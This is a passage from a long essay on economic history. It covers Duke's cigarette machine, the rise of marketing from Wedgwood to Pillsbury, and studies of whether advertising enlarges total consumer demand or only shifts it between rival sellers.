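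Hannah therefore puts much of the blame on American Tobacco. Between 1893 and 1899 the company's costs fell by nearly as much as the tax rose, so it could have absorbed most of the tax increase. Instead, its average wholesale price rose almost every year for more than a decade after 1897. Duke wanted cigarette profits to pay for taking over the rest of the tobacco industry. He lost $4.1 million selling chewing tobacco below cost between 1895 and 1898, then bought many of the competitors he had weakened. He also moved toward expensive Turkish cigarettes, which earned more than twice the profit of ordinary ones, and let his best-selling cheap brand decline.

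The strongest evidence for this comes from the small independent makers. They sold to the same public and paid the same taxes as American Tobacco, but their cigarette sales doubled between 1895 and 1904 while American Tobacco's fell.

Taste also mattered. Americans used more chewing tobacco than smoking tobacco until about 1908, and those who took up smoking usually chose cigars. Hannah doubts that bans on cigarette sales in fifteen states made much difference, because few people there smoked cigarettes anyway. Taste is hard to separate from price, though. Weight for weight, a cigarette cost an American about four times as much as chewing or pipe tobacco, while a British smoker paid only about 75 percent more for cigarettes than for pipe tobacco. Hannah considers the possibility that Americans bought cigars and Turkish cigarettes because they were rich enough to be choosy, but manufacturers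 were also advertising those products.

British manufacturers used the same Bonsack machine with very different results. W. D. & H. O. Wills of Bristol concentrated on cigarettes and sold its Woodbine brand at five for a penny. Before tax, the leading American brand cost about three-quarters more. A Woodbine may have contained a quarter less tobacco, which would explain some of the difference. Wills still made higher profits on cigarettes than American Tobacco did, and Britain installed twice as many Bonsack machines as the United States, though its tobacco market was less than one-fifth the size.

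### What changed after 1913

In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the breakup of American Tobacco. One of the successor companies, R. J. Reynolds, had never made cigarettes, because Duke had not allowed it to. In 1913 it launched Camel, a blend of American and Turkish tobaccos. According to the Economic Historian's *Smoke and Mirrors*, Reynolds prepared the public with newspaper advertisements that at first gave only the name, then announced that the Camels were coming. The blend was as good as its competitors' and cost less. By 1917 Camel had more than a third of the American market.

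Camel's success came from a new product, a lower price, heavy advertising and the return of competition, all at once, so we can't tell from it what advertising would have done alone. The war also helped, as Congress paid for cigarettes in soldiers' rations in 1917. The New Republic, reviewing Sarah Milov's history *The Cigarette*, reports that cigarettes rose from 7 percent of American tobacco consumption in 1914 to 20 percent in 1920.

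The recovery had begun before Camel went on sale, with sales nearly quadrupling between 1905 and 1912. Hannah suggests that Duke may have eased his policy under the threat of an antitrust suit, or learned from the British, but admits that the reason is unknown. Americans did not reach Britain's 1912 level of cigarette consumption per head until the late 1920s, more than forty years after Duke adopted the machine.

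### What happened to the hand rollers

Duke's immigrant rollers earned 70 cents per thousand cigarettes, or $8 to $10 a week. This was good money in Durham, where the average man made less than $300 a year. After the first machine arrived in 1884, some of the rollers threatened to destroy it, and its mechanic received death threats. The rollers then formed a union, apparently the first of its kind in North Carolina. As the machines improved, Duke limited how many cigarettes the rollers could make and cut their pay by two-thirds. He also hired cheaper local workers, whom the immigrants had trained, so at first many immigrants were losing work to other hand rollers as well as to machines. By 1888 the last of the immigrant rollers were gone. That August, someone wrote to a union journal that machinery "is the curse of the laborer," in a letter quoted by ANCHOR, an online history of North Carolina.

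Hannah estimates that Duke's 24 machines were doing the work of 1,080 hand rollers by 1889. This doesn't mean that 1,080 people lost their jobs. Duke's output in 1883 needed only about 100 rollers, each making the expected 2,500 cigarettes a day, and he could never have sold so many cigarettes in 1889 if he had still paid people to roll them. The machines also created some jobs. In 1889 Duke employed 350 girls to make and pack cigarettes, and paid them less than half of what the immigrant men had earned.

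Few of the rollers could have moved into these jobs. Dolores Janiewski's *Sisterhood Denied* describes how Durham's tobacco companies divided factory work by race and sex. From the 1880s on, the Duke factory gave packing jobs to white women. White men later ran nearly all the cigarette machines, and Black workers mostly prepared the leaf, hauled and cleaned.

Most of the immigrants went back north, according to Facing South, and the histories don't cover what they did there. Some stayed in the South, and many of those became merchants. Moses Gladstein, who had recruited the others for Duke, received a $1,000 buyout, while the ordinary rollers reportedly got $25. Gladstein used his money to open a dry goods store in Durham with his brother.

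## Did mass production create marketing, or is marketing older?

Between about 1870 and 1920, American businesses built much of what people now recognize as marketing. Duke's cigarette advertising was one small part of it. Other firms put food into branded packages, advertised in national magazines, sold by post, opened chains of shops and paid people to study customers. Mass production may have caused all this, but some sellers had used similar methods long before the railroads.

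### Getting past the storekeeper

In an American country store of 1870, the goods sat behind the counter, and many came in barrels and sacks with no maker's name on them. A customer asked for a pound of oatmeal and the storekeeper scooped it out. According to *The Marketing Revolution*, a Vanderbilt University course outline, he also chose the suppliers, told customers what to buy, haggled over the price, gave credit and arranged delivery. A manufacturer who had to sell a large volume every week could do little to influence him.

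Packages and trademarks let manufacturers appeal directly to customers. A sealed box could survive a long rail journey, gave some assurance that nobody had adulterated the contents, and had room for a name. Customers who had seen the name in an advertisement could ask for the product, and the storekeeper then had to order it from his wholesaler, who had to keep it in stock. Marketers call this "pull", because the customer draws the goods through the distribution channel. In "push", a salesman persuades a wholesaler to take more. Fitzgerald (2007), in *Marketing and Distribution*, points out that the maker of a popular brand could also gain some control over the retail price by threatening to withdraw the brand from a shop.

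According to Fitzgerald, Americans associated oatmeal with invalids and expatriate Scots until the American Cereal Company, which grew out of Henry Crowell's merger with his competitors, turned it into a breakfast cereal called Quaker Oats. The man in Quaker dress on the package suggested honesty and plain living, though the company had no connection with the Society of Friends. Other mills could make oatmeal, but they couldn't sell it under that picture. An Ohio mill had registered the picture as a trademark in 1877, five years before Crowell automated his own mill.

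Some products needed more explanation than oatmeal. Colgate had to persuade skeptical customers to clean their teeth before it could sell them toothpaste, and Gillette had to make daily shaving a habit when many men wore beards. Coca-Cola started as a nerve tonic, and by 1900 its makers were advertising it nationwide, increasingly as an ordinary drink.

### Magazines, catalogs and chains

National brands needed a way to reach the whole country at once. In 1893 Frank Munsey cut the price of his monthly magazine to ten cents, hoping that a much larger readership would attract advertisers. Within a few years *Munsey's*, *McClure's* and the *Ladies' Home Journal* were carrying hundreds of advertisements in an issue. Soap and cereal companies paid for much of each magazine through their advertising, which kept the price low for readers.

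Advertising agents had worked since the 1840s, mostly as brokers of newspaper space. A manufacturer who wanted to advertise in a hundred towns had no easy way to learn what each newspaper charged or whether it had printed the notice. The agent knew the papers and took a commission on the space. As agencies competed for clients, they began to write the advertisements and later to plan whole campaigns. Fitzgerald puts American spending on advertising in 1917 at about $1 billion.

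Mail-order houses such as Montgomery Ward, founded in 1872, and Sears, Roebuck sold to people who lived far from any large shop. This was a huge market, since only 26 percent of Americans lived in towns of 2,500 or more in 1870, and only 46 percent in 1910. The companies mailed out catalogs, farmers mailed back orders, and the goods went by rail to the nearest station. The railroads made this possible by growing from 46,800 miles of track in 1869 to 240,000 in 1913. The Post Office helped by starting free delivery to farms in 1896 and a parcel service in 1913.

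Buying from a catalog requires trust because the customer pays for something he hasn't seen. The business publisher Arch Shaw addressed this problem in an article that later made him known as a founder of marketing studies. In *Some Problems in Market Distribution*, Shaw (1912) distinguished sale in bulk, where the buyer inspects the actual goods, from sale by sample and sale by description. A buyer can rely on a sample only if the rest of the shipment matches it, and on a description only if every unit is what the seller says it is. Machines that made thousands of identical goods therefore helped sellers even when there was no surplus to sell.

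Retailing changed less than this suggests. Department stores put fixed prices on their goods, and chain stores bought for many branches at once, often straight from the manufacturer. But both were mostly in cities, and Fitzgerald notes that the general store remained the center of trade in small towns and the countryside. Britain also had national chains by 1914, but retailers with fewer than ten shops still held 80 percent of the British market in 1915.

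The comparison with Britain also shows that geography mattered. By 1851 half of the British lived in towns of at least 20,000 people. Manufacturers such as Cadbury and Lever Brothers built strong brands but seldom needed to take over distribution as American firms did, because specialist wholesalers could easily reach people in these towns. In Germany and France, companies that made branded consumer goods remained less developed than those in Britain or the United States until after the Second World War.

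Market research began partly as a way to sell advertising. Tadajewski and Jones (2014), in *Historical Research in Marketing Theory and Practice*, trace it to several sources, including the psychologists Harlow Gale and Walter Dill Scott, who studied how advertisements affected people, and a research bureau at Harvard that Shaw paid for. Charles Coolidge Parlin ran research at the Curtis Publishing Company, which owned the *Ladies' Home Journal* and had an interest in showing manufacturers who its readers were. Between 1902 and 1910 George Waldron used tax registers, city directories and the census to tell advertisers how many people in a place could read and what people in various occupations earned.

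### Why universities took up the subject

The first American marketing courses began in the academic year 1902–03, at the universities of Illinois, Michigan and California, according to Witkowski (2010), in *The American Marketing Journal, the National Marketing Review, and the Intellectual Origins*. None of the surviving course names includes the word "marketing". Michigan offered "Distributive and Regulative Industries in the United States", and Simon Litman at Berkeley taught "Technique of Trade and Commerce".

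The teachers had almost nothing to assign. James Hagerty, who started a course on the distribution of products at Ohio State in 1905, interviewed businessmen and sent his students to do the same. Litman had less success with the wholesalers and warehouse managers he approached, who were afraid of giving away what they knew. Some also doubted that universities should teach merchandising at all.

Germany had courses slightly earlier. *Marketing Theory and Practices* (2017), a chapter of *Marketing: A Critical Textbook*, adds that many of the American pioneers had learned from economists trained there in the German Historical School. Its members studied particular markets closely before generalizing, and expected governments to step in when a market was unfair.

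These teachers had little economic theory about distribution to draw on. *Scholarly Research in Marketing* (Wilkie and Moore, 2003) explains that economic theory concentrated on production, treated land, labor and capital as the sources of value, and paid little attention to storing, transporting and selling goods. That was understandable while most trade was local, but by 1900 goods were passing through long chains of firms that no theory described.

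Prices rose steadily after 1896, and the public mostly wanted to know why things cost so much. Farmers complained that they received only a small part of what shoppers paid for food, and both farmers and shoppers suspected the middlemen. Scholars called the gap between what farmers received and what shoppers paid "the marketing problem". They asked whether there were too many wholesalers, whether advertising raised or lowered prices, and whether shoppers needed services such as credit. Few of these questions would have been the first concern of a manufacturer with unsold goods. The long fall in prices that David Wells and others had blamed on overproduction ended before the first marketing course began.

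Shaw's article comes closer to the surplus story. He argued that production had outgrown the existing means of distribution, and that businesses had to organize distribution better if factories were to use their full capacity. He wrote that society could no more afford a badly adjusted system of distribution than "inefficient and wasteful methods of production". He also defended the middleman, who stored goods and risked being left with them if demand fell.

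Shaw saw trademarks as a way to avoid competing on price. A miller with ordinary flour had to accept the going price or undercut it. If he convinced buyers that his flour was different, he could sell it above that price, at what Shaw called "the market plus". Shaw thought society gained from this, because it encouraged producers to offer goods that suited different people.

Other writers borrowed from Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who broke factory jobs into small steps to find the most efficient way to do each one. If Taylor's methods sped up production, firms had to sell the extra output. Charles Hoyt's *Scientific Sales Management* (1913) so broke the salesman's job into steps too, and treated selling as a skill that firms could teach rather than a gift. Duffy, Bruce and Moroko (2020), in *Customer Orientation*, argue that the idea that a firm should start from its customers'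 wishes came from Taylor's movement rather than from marketing.

The founders had more than one reason to think distribution was the unsolved problem. Shaw and Taylor's followers worried that factories could make more than the distribution channels could carry, while farmers and shoppers thought distribution already cost too much.

### One flour company's history

In 1960 Robert Keith, an executive at the Pillsbury flour company, published a four-page article on how his company had changed since its founding in 1869. The article became one of the best-known accounts of marketing's history.

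In Keith's account, Pillsbury spent about its first sixty years in a production era. It had good wheat, water power and machinery, and it hired salesmen almost as an afterthought. In the sales era, from the 1930s, it put much more effort into persuading people to buy what it made. The marketing era began around 1950. By then Pillsbury could make many new products, such as cake mixes, and had to choose among them, so it gave a marketing department the job of finding out what customers wanted. Stephen Shaw, a marketing writer, not the founder of the same surname, quotes Keith as saying that companies "revolve around the customer, not the other way around".

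Others had said much the same before Keith. Marketing Week's *Companies keep selling marketing credo short* quotes General Electric's 1952 announcement that it would bring in the marketing man "at the beginning rather than the end of the production cycle". Keith mainly added a history leading up to this idea, and textbooks then applied his history of one company to business as a whole.

Indiana University's *Marketing*, a current online textbook, still teaches the sequence, but with later dates. Its production era lasts until the 1950s, its sales era covers the 1950s and 1960s, and its marketing era starts in the 1970s, two decades after Pillsbury's began in Keith's account. The textbook allows that individual firms could think differently from their era, but this makes the eras hard to test, since any firm that doesn't fit becomes an exception.

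Keith's history also conflicts with the story of the surplus. In the Indiana textbook, early manufacturers could assume that people would buy whatever they made, because factory goods were scarce and demand was high. Manufacturers in the story of Duke and the cigarette machine were already struggling to find buyers in the 1880s. In both accounts, output overtook demand and business then had to learn to sell, but the dates are more than half a century apart. *Marketing: A Critical Textbook* puts this change in the first two decades of the twentieth century. If output has overtaken demand in several periods, a surplus alone can't explain why modern marketing appeared in one of them.

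### What the critics found

Pillsbury's own history doesn't fit Keith's account well. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Why Did Older Mills Dislike Spring Wheat?* dates a color poster for Pillsbury's Best flour to about 1890, the middle of the supposed production era. Other large millers were turning to branded flour in the same decade. One poster doesn't show that Pillsbury studied its customers, but a company that thought selling was incidental would hardly have needed it. A few years after Keith's article appeared, the authorities charged and fined Pillsbury for its part in a price-fixing cartel, so it evidently had not given up older ways of dealing with competition.

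The marketing historian Stanley Hollander argued in a 1986 essay, *The Marketing Concept: A Déjà Vu*, that businesses had professed devotion to the customer long before the 1950s. Witkowski reports that Hollander also counted business books in library catalogs and found, for 1912, only three titles on marketing but 71 on advertising and 48 on salesmanship. Searching only for the word "marketing" would therefore miss most of what was written on the subject. The count is good evidence that people in the production era wanted advice on how to sell, though it doesn't show how many firms followed that advice.

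Ronald Fullerton made the broadest attack on the idea of a production era in a 1988 article on Britain, Germany and the United States. He reasoned that manufacturers in such an era should have faced eager buyers and little competition. The business histories of all three countries instead described fierce competition, repeated gluts, and customers suspicious of factory goods. He also pointed to institutions that the production-era account left out, including the agencies, wholesalers, traveling salesmen and large shops that had grown up during those years.

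Fullerton dated the beginnings of modern marketing to about 1750 in Britain and about 1830 in Germany and the United States, followed by a long period, starting in the mid-nineteenth century, when its main institutions took shape. He thought deliberate selling had developed along with industrial production because manufacturers needed both. His account contradicts Keith's dates, but not the idea that factories and marketing were connected.

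His later research on Germany looked more deeply at one trade, book publishing. *The Foundations of Marketing Practice* (2016) uses more than seventy years of trade newspapers to follow publishers between 1815 and 1890, and credits their aggressive marketing with driving the rapid growth of the book market. *The historical development of segmentation* (Fullerton, 2012) shows that the trade had practiced segmentation for a century before anyone wrote a theory of it. Segmentation means dividing buyers into groups and offering each something different. According to Fullerton, the theory came when it did partly because universities were expanding and businesspeople wanted to learn faster.

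The German book trade is strong evidence that sophisticated marketing existed before the cigarette machine, but weaker evidence that marketing made the market grow. The trade newspapers were written by and for people who believed in their own business and may have overstated the effect of marketing. Sales could also have grown because more Germans learned to read and printing became cheaper over the same decades.

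*The Myth of the Marketing Revolution* (Jones and Richardson, 2007) also disputes Keith's account, and Tadajewski and Jones cite it when they call the histories in many textbooks "misleading". The start of British marketing education is similarly disputed. *Exploring the Origins of Marketing Thought and Practice in the United Kingdom* (Tadajewski, Pressey and Jones) describes teaching at the University of Birmingham from early in the twentieth century, although writers usually date British marketing education to the 1960s. The Birmingham teaching covered customer satisfaction and the worry that people were becoming immune to advertising.

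The potter Josiah Wedgwood (1730–1795) is the critics' most famous example. He sold through catalogs, traveling salesmen and an elegant London showroom. He courted the royal family and the nobility because he expected the middle classes to copy them. When Queen Charlotte ordered a tea service, he named his cream-colored pottery Queen's Ware. In the slump of 1772, with stock unsold, he worked out which of his costs were fixed and saw that cutting prices could raise sales enough to lower the cost of each piece.

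By 1772 Wedgwood had made roughly the calculation that American manufacturers would make a century later, though he had no railroads or continuous-process machines. He also saw that transport mattered, and was a leading promoter of the canal that linked the Staffordshire potteries to the ports. His career is therefore evidence against the usual dates for when marketing began, but it gives some support to the usual explanation.

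Companies did change how they organized marketing around the time Keith was writing. Fitzgerald considers the eras a workable guide to shifts of emphasis inside companies, and notes that British and American firms in the 1920s still treated selling as a separate job that came after manufacturing. A few leading companies studied customers before deciding what to make. Procter & Gamble, for instance, tested and developed the cooking fat Crisco before launching it in 1911. But firms mostly waited until the 1950s and 1960s to put research, product development and production under a marketing department. Keith could therefore be right about who had gained power at Pillsbury, even if he was wrong that the company had once neglected to sell.

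### Methods, scale and cause

Much of the disagreement comes from running together the selling methods, the scale on which firms used them, and the reason they did so.

Very few of the methods were new in 1870. Jars of fish sauce from Pompeii carried the name of their maker, Scaurus, and a mosaic in his house showed jars labeled as the best of their kind. One of his containers was found in southern France. Historians disagree about whether to call such marks brands, but the marks identified the maker to distant buyers and gave them a reason to prefer his sauce. Wedgwood later added catalogs and celebrity customers. The clearest novelty of the period after 1870 was probably the attempt to study buyers with experiments and statistics, which began near the end of that period.

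The strongest evidence for a break is the new scale and organization of selling. Wedgwood and his partner could direct most of their own selling, while a cereal company of 1910 relied on an agency that planned its campaign, magazines that reached readers in every state, a salaried sales force, and railroads that could restock a grocer a thousand miles away. Selling had become work for large numbers of specialists, and universities had begun to train them. Fitzgerald cautions that historians have studied mainly big companies that sold consumer goods, so nobody knows how much smaller firms and makers of industrial goods took part.

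Surplus explains marketing much better in some trades than in others. It fits soap, flour and matches fairly well, since a brand could bring the same customer back every week. It even fits pig iron, where a brand protected a firm's share of a shrinking market. Nineteenth-century trade journals often reported that when demand fell, the ironmakers who suffered most were those that hadn't built a reputation for their brand.

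This explanation doesn't fit other important sellers well. Patent medicine companies were among the earliest and heaviest advertisers in both Britain and America, and they needed little more than bottles, ingredients and a persuasive story. Mail-order houses and department stores had no factories to keep busy when they started. They grew because railroads and cities had brought many customers within reach, and those customers had more to spend. British real wages rose by about 60 percent between 1860 and 1900. Fitzgerald doubts that higher wages and lower prices were enough alone, since companies also had to change people's habits, but a company can want to change habits even when it has no surplus to sell.

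Henry Ford is even stronger evidence that mass production doesn't have to lead to advertising. He ran the most famous mass-production plant in the world, but Fitzgerald describes him as personally uninterested in selling and spending very little on advertising. Ford needed dealers to sell and repair the cars. But he also cut the price of a Model T touring car from $850 to $360 between 1908 and 1916, and for most of those years he had more trouble making enough cars than finding buyers.

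## Does marketing enlarge total demand or move it between sellers?

The Committee on Recent Economic Changes (1929), reporting on the boom that had begun in 1922, concluded that business need never run out of wants to satisfy. It considered wants "almost insatiable", since each want that people satisfied made way for another, and it saw "a boundless field before us". Its members included Herbert Hoover, who became president that year, the trade union leader William Green, and Arch Shaw, the publisher who had written about distribution in 1912. They took their title from David Wells's book of forty years earlier, which had instead described producers struggling with falling prices.

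The committee's evidence was mostly about incomes. The purchasing power of wages grew by 0.5 percent a year between 1896 and 1913, and by 2.1 percent a year between 1922 and 1927. Families could pay for food, clothing and shelter and still have money left for what the committee called "optional consumption". They also had more free time and spent money to fill it, at the cinema or at the country's 2,000 tourist camps for motorists.

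Many households still had things to buy. Among homes with electricity in 1928, fewer than a third had a washing machine and fewer than one in twenty had an electric refrigerator. About 70 percent of all American homes had no radio.

The committee gave advertising some of the credit for the boom. Advertisers could address a huge country in one language, and manufacturers who built up demand in advance could keep their factories running evenly. But the committee couldn't tell what people would have bought without the advertisements. People would surely have bought more anyway, because real wages were growing four times as fast as before the war. Wants for particular goods could still run short, since cotton mills worked part time and coal mines struggled even in the boom. Demand then collapsed in the early 1930s because people had lost the money or the confidence to buy, since their wants can't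 have disappeared so quickly.

### Buying sooner

Installment credit let people buy things before they had saved the money. Sewing machine companies had sold this way for decades, and in the 1920s the practice spread to cars, radios and household appliances. General Motors opened its own finance company in 1919, and by the mid-1920s Americans were buying most of their new cars on credit.

Credit raises sales most while it is spreading. Suppose that every year 100 families in a town finish saving for a washing machine and buy one. If the dealer starts offering credit, next year's buyers can buy now along with this year's, and he sells 200 machines. The following year he sells 100 again. His sales stay higher only if credit also brings in families who would never have saved enough to buy a machine.

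General Motors also restyled its cars every year, so a car that still ran well soon looked old. Charles Kettering, the company's head of research, defended the practice in a 1929 article called "Keep the Consumer Dissatisfied". If owners replace their cars every four years instead of every six, manufacturers can sell 50 percent more cars to the same number of drivers. That would increase demand for cars, though owners would have to spend less on other things, save less, borrow or earn more to pay for them. Yearly models also moved buyers from one company to another. Henry Ford kept the Model T for nearly two decades and lost so many customers to Chevrolet that he stopped production in 1927 to prepare a new car.

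### Galbraith's dependence effect

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith also thought business could keep creating wants, but he considered this a reason to value its products less. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), he argued that production in a rich country creates many of the wants that economists cited to justify producing ever more. People want what their neighbors have just bought, and manufacturers advertise to make them want more. Galbraith called this the dependence effect, because the wants depend on the process that satisfies them. If a company must persuade people to want a new breakfast cereal, selling it to them doesn't prove that they are better off than before the campaign. He thought Americans therefore spent too much on private goods and too little on public ones, such as schools and parks.

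Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He agreed that people would not want nearly everything they want beyond basic needs, such as food and shelter, if nobody produced it. But he argued that this doesn't make those wants unimportant. People learn to want novels because novelists write them and other people enjoy them, and literature still matters. Hayek also denied that a manufacturer could decide what people will want, since each one competes with all the others and with everything else that shapes taste. He placed Galbraith among critics of free enterprise who had been declaring the problem of production solved for more than a century.

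Hayek's example refutes a general rule that learned wants don't matter, but it doesn't show that every advertised want matters, so Galbraith could still be right about the cereal. The two men disagreed less about demand than their argument suggests. Both believed that what producers do leads people to want new things, and neither measured how much more people bought as a result. Employment doesn't depend on who was right about welfare, because a factory needs workers whether or not its products are worth having.

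Employment depends on whether the new wants add to total spending. When Galbraith returned to the subject in a later book, the economist Robert Solow doubted that advertising much affected how people divided their money among broad categories such as food, clothing and cars, or how much they saved.

### Where the extra money could come from

If advertising persuades a family to buy a vacuum cleaner, the family has to cut other purchases, save less, borrow, or earn more to pay for it. Cutting other purchases leaves total spending unchanged.

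Saving less raises spending at once. A family that takes home $60,000 and saves $6,000 can spend 2.2 percent more by saving $4,800 instead. Wang and Gambaro (2019) point out in *The Relationship between Advertising and Consumption* that consumption in the economy as a whole can rise only if saving falls. This holds for a given level of income, but in a slump, extra spending can put idle workers and factories to use and so raise income too. When workers and factories are already busy, lower saving leaves less for investment, and the economy may produce less later on. A family also can't keep reducing its saving year after year.

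Earning more can raise consumption permanently. Someone who sees an advertisement for a holiday might take extra shifts to pay for it, if an employer has shifts to offer.

Information about new goods can work in either of these ways, because people may save less or work more once they know about something worth buying. Advertising can also change how much families can afford to buy, by raising or lowering prices. Bagwell contrasts two views of this effect. On the informative view, advertisements tell buyers about more products and prices, so sellers have to compete harder and prices fall. On the persuasive view, advertisements make buyers loyal to a brand, so its maker can charge more. Advertising might also lower prices by increasing a firm's sales enough to cut its unit costs, although the firm must also recover the cost of the advertisements.

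Rivals' advertisements may also cancel each other out, leaving total sales unchanged however much the firms spend. Much of the advertising by Duke and the other cigarette makers probably cancelled out in this way.

### Sales of whole industries

Neil Borden of Harvard Business School spent nearly five years on the first large study of these questions, *The Economic Effects of Advertising* (1942). The widow of an advertising executive had paid for the research. Time reported Borden's general verdict that advertising would remain good and indispensable as long as the United States kept private enterprise.

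Borden's findings on particular products were less favorable to advertising. He looked at total sales of a type of product, such as cigars, rather than sales of one brand, and concluded that these totals depended mainly on social conditions and habits. Advertising could speed up growth that was already under way, as it did for cigarettes and refrigerators, but it could not stop the long decline of cigars. Lettuce sales grew rapidly with very little advertising.

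Case histories like these can't isolate the effect of advertising, because prices, incomes and fashions were changing too. Hotchkiss (1942), reviewing Borden's *The Economic Effects of Advertising*, noted that Borden admitted he could not get all the facts he wanted.

Later researchers used statistics to separate these influences. Grabowski (1977), in *The Effects of Advertising on Intraindustry Shifts in Demand*, found that advertising changed market shares in cigarettes, soft drinks, cereals and beer, but not gasoline. In most industries, advertising had little effect on total sales, except in some that advertised heavily.

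Cigarettes in West Germany may have been one of the exceptions. In *Advertising and Industry Sales*, Leeflang and Reuijl (1985) found in yearly, two-monthly and monthly figures that advertising increased the whole industry's sales, although its effect weakened over time. This contradicted a well-known earlier study that had supported the idea that the brands' advertisements canceled each other out. But smokers may have paid for the extra cigarettes by buying less of something else.

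### Does advertising lead consumption or follow it?

Advertising and consumer spending tend to rise and fall together. This is weak evidence that advertising increases spending, because many firms set their advertising budgets as a percentage of sales and so advertise more when people buy more.

Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, tried to find out whether advertising or consumption came first. They used Granger's definition of causation, under which advertising causes consumption if past advertising figures improve a forecast that already uses past consumption. They had American data for the 80 quarters from 1956 to 1975. They built their forecasting equations on the first 60 quarters and tested them on the last 20, where an equation that merely fitted the earlier data would probably forecast badly.

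Adding past consumption to forecasts of advertising reduced their average squared error by 26 percent. An improvement this large would occur by chance a little less than one time in ten. Adding past advertising to forecasts of consumption reduced their error by only 5 percent, which could easily be chance. The results are consistent with the view that consumers' spending determines advertising budgets and that advertising has no lasting effect on their spending.

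The test could have missed some effects. Advertising and consumption were strongly correlated within the same quarter, and the method can't tell which changed first within it. Ashley and colleagues thought it implausible that advertising would raise spending so quickly and then have no further effect. They also warned that the method is poorly suited to detecting slow cultural change. This matters because Galbraith was writing about how a whole society learns to want more.

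Hu and Sanyal (2016), in *Advertisement Spending and Income*, reached a similar answer with a longer American series. They found that changes in national output came before changes in advertising between 1900 and 2007. However, Marattin (2008), in *The Impact of Advertising on Aggregate Consumption*, estimated that advertising raised consumption in Italy between 1980 and 2000. His figures imply that 10 percent more advertising would raise consumption by about 0.3 percent at first and 1.6 percent in the long run. His fairly simple model may not fully separate the effect of advertising on spending from the effect of spending on advertising budgets.

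### A model of the whole economy

Molinari and Turino (2018), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, built a mathematical model of the American economy in which households decide how much to work, save and buy, while firms choose their prices and advertising. They assumed that an advertisement makes people less satisfied with the amount of a product they already have.

Molinari and Turino's model includes a measure of how far rivals' advertisements cancel out, from 0, where a firm loses nothing when its rivals advertise, to 1, where the advertisements cancel completely. They began by treating every value in that range as equally likely, then fitted the model to quarterly data from 1976 to 2006. Their estimate was 0.59, with a 90 percent range from 0.35 to 0.82. On these figures, advertising both takes customers from rivals and enlarges the market.

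They then compared the economy with an otherwise identical one that banned advertising. The table gives the long-run effects of allowing it.

| | Estimated effect | 90% range | Effect if rivals' advertisements canceled completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | +6.8% | +0.4% to +17.3% | −1.6% |
| Hours worked | +11.0% | +1.6% to +25.3% | +1.0% |
| Total output | +6.4% | +0.5% to +16.9% | −1.6% |
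| Wages | −2.5% | −6.3% to −0.3% | 0 |

In the model, people want more goods and are willing to work longer to pay for them. The additional labor lowers wages, so firms hire more of it and output rises. Lower saving matters only in the short run. When advertising increases for a few quarters, people spend more and save less, so investment falls and total output hardly changes.

By this account, advertising makes people worse off because the additional goods don't make up for the additional work. The loss equals about 5 percent of their consumption if judged by the tastes they would have had without advertising, and about 1 percent if judged by the tastes they have after seeing the advertisements. Molinari and Turino consider their results consistent with Galbraith.

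If advertisements completely canceled each other out, people would still work slightly more than if advertising were banned, because someone has to make the advertisements. But they would consume less, because some workers would be making advertisements instead of other goods. Marketing could therefore create jobs in selling without creating any demand for the products.

This is the best evidence here for the third claim in the argument from marketing's history, that marketing raised total demand. However, the estimated effect on consumption ranges from almost nothing to 17 percent and depends on an assumption about how advertisements affect desire. The employment result also supports the optimistic argument about AI less than it may appear to. Employment rises in the model because people want to work more and can always find work. If AI had replaced many workers, they would already want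 jobs, and wanting more goods would not give them the income to buy those goods.

### Television advertising for 288 brands

Data on individual products let economists measure the effect of advertising without a model of the whole economy. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) studied 288 large American brands of packaged goods, such as soft drinks, from 2010 to 2014. It matched weekly sales in more than 12,000 stores with estimates of how many people in each television market had seen each brand's advertisements.

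Firms advertise most where and when they expect people to buy, so a simple comparison of advertising and sales would be misleading. But advertisers can't control exactly when and where their advertisements run. They buy as much as 80 percent of television advertising well in advance, often in bulk, and prices and available slots vary from city to city. A brand may get more advertising in one city than in another for reasons unrelated to demand. Shapiro and colleagues used the variation that remained after accounting for seasons, national trends and permanent differences between stores. As a check, they compared neighboring counties in different television markets and got nearly the same results.

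For the median brand, a 1 percent increase in advertising raised sales by 0.014 percent, counting later purchases as well as immediate ones. Doubling its advertising would therefore raise sales by about 1 percent. The mean effect was 0.023 percent. For two-thirds of the brands, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. Before they allowed for where and when firms advertised, the median effect appeared to be 0.030 percent, more than twice as large.

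Most of the brands seem to have advertised too much. At a typical profit margin, the median brand lost about 88 cents of every dollar it spent on advertising in a given week. Only about a third of the brands earned more with their whole advertising schedule than they would have without advertising. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that some managers believe flawed studies that exaggerate the benefits, while others fear for their careers if their advertising proves unprofitable. In reviews of earlier published research, the average effect was above 0.15 percent, more than six times the new mean.

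These figures are for the advertised brand's own sales, including those to customers it won from rivals. The effect on all brands' combined sales is probably smaller, unless the advertisements also help competitors. Yet in the model by Molinari and Turino, a 1 percent increase in the accumulated effect of advertising raises demand by about 0.1 percent, more than four times the mean for these brands. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, though advertising may work better for cars or holidays than for packaged food. The gap is a reason to doubt that advertising raises total consumption by as much as 7 percent.

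The study of 288 brands can't settle the question alone, because it compares weeks and places within a five-year period. A soft drink company that has advertised for a century may have changed what people drink with their meals, and the effect of a few more advertisements in one city would reveal little about that. Most of the brands were also well established, so the results may not apply to new products.

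### New products and familiar ones

Experiments from the 1980s suggest that advertising does raise sales more for new products. Leonard Lodish and colleagues (1995) analyzed tests in which cable companies sent different television advertisements to different households and researchers tracked what each household bought. For established products, a 1 percent increase in advertising raised sales by 0.05 percent on average, and the effect was considerably larger for new ones. This makes sense if advertising works partly by telling people that a product exists, since most shoppers already know about established products like Coca-Cola.

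In 2015, Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis reported a similar difference in an online experiment. eBay stopped paying for search advertisements in part of the United States, and its sales there hardly changed because people who already used the site found it anyway. The advertisements did increase purchases by people who had rarely or never used eBay, although many of these people might otherwise have bought the same things elsewhere. This fits the analyst Eric Seufert's view that digital advertising routes demand.

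A new product may add little to demand. Camel was a new cigarette in 1913, but many of its buyers already smoked. Advertising is more likely to create demand when the whole type of product is unfamiliar, as toothpaste and electric refrigerators once were.

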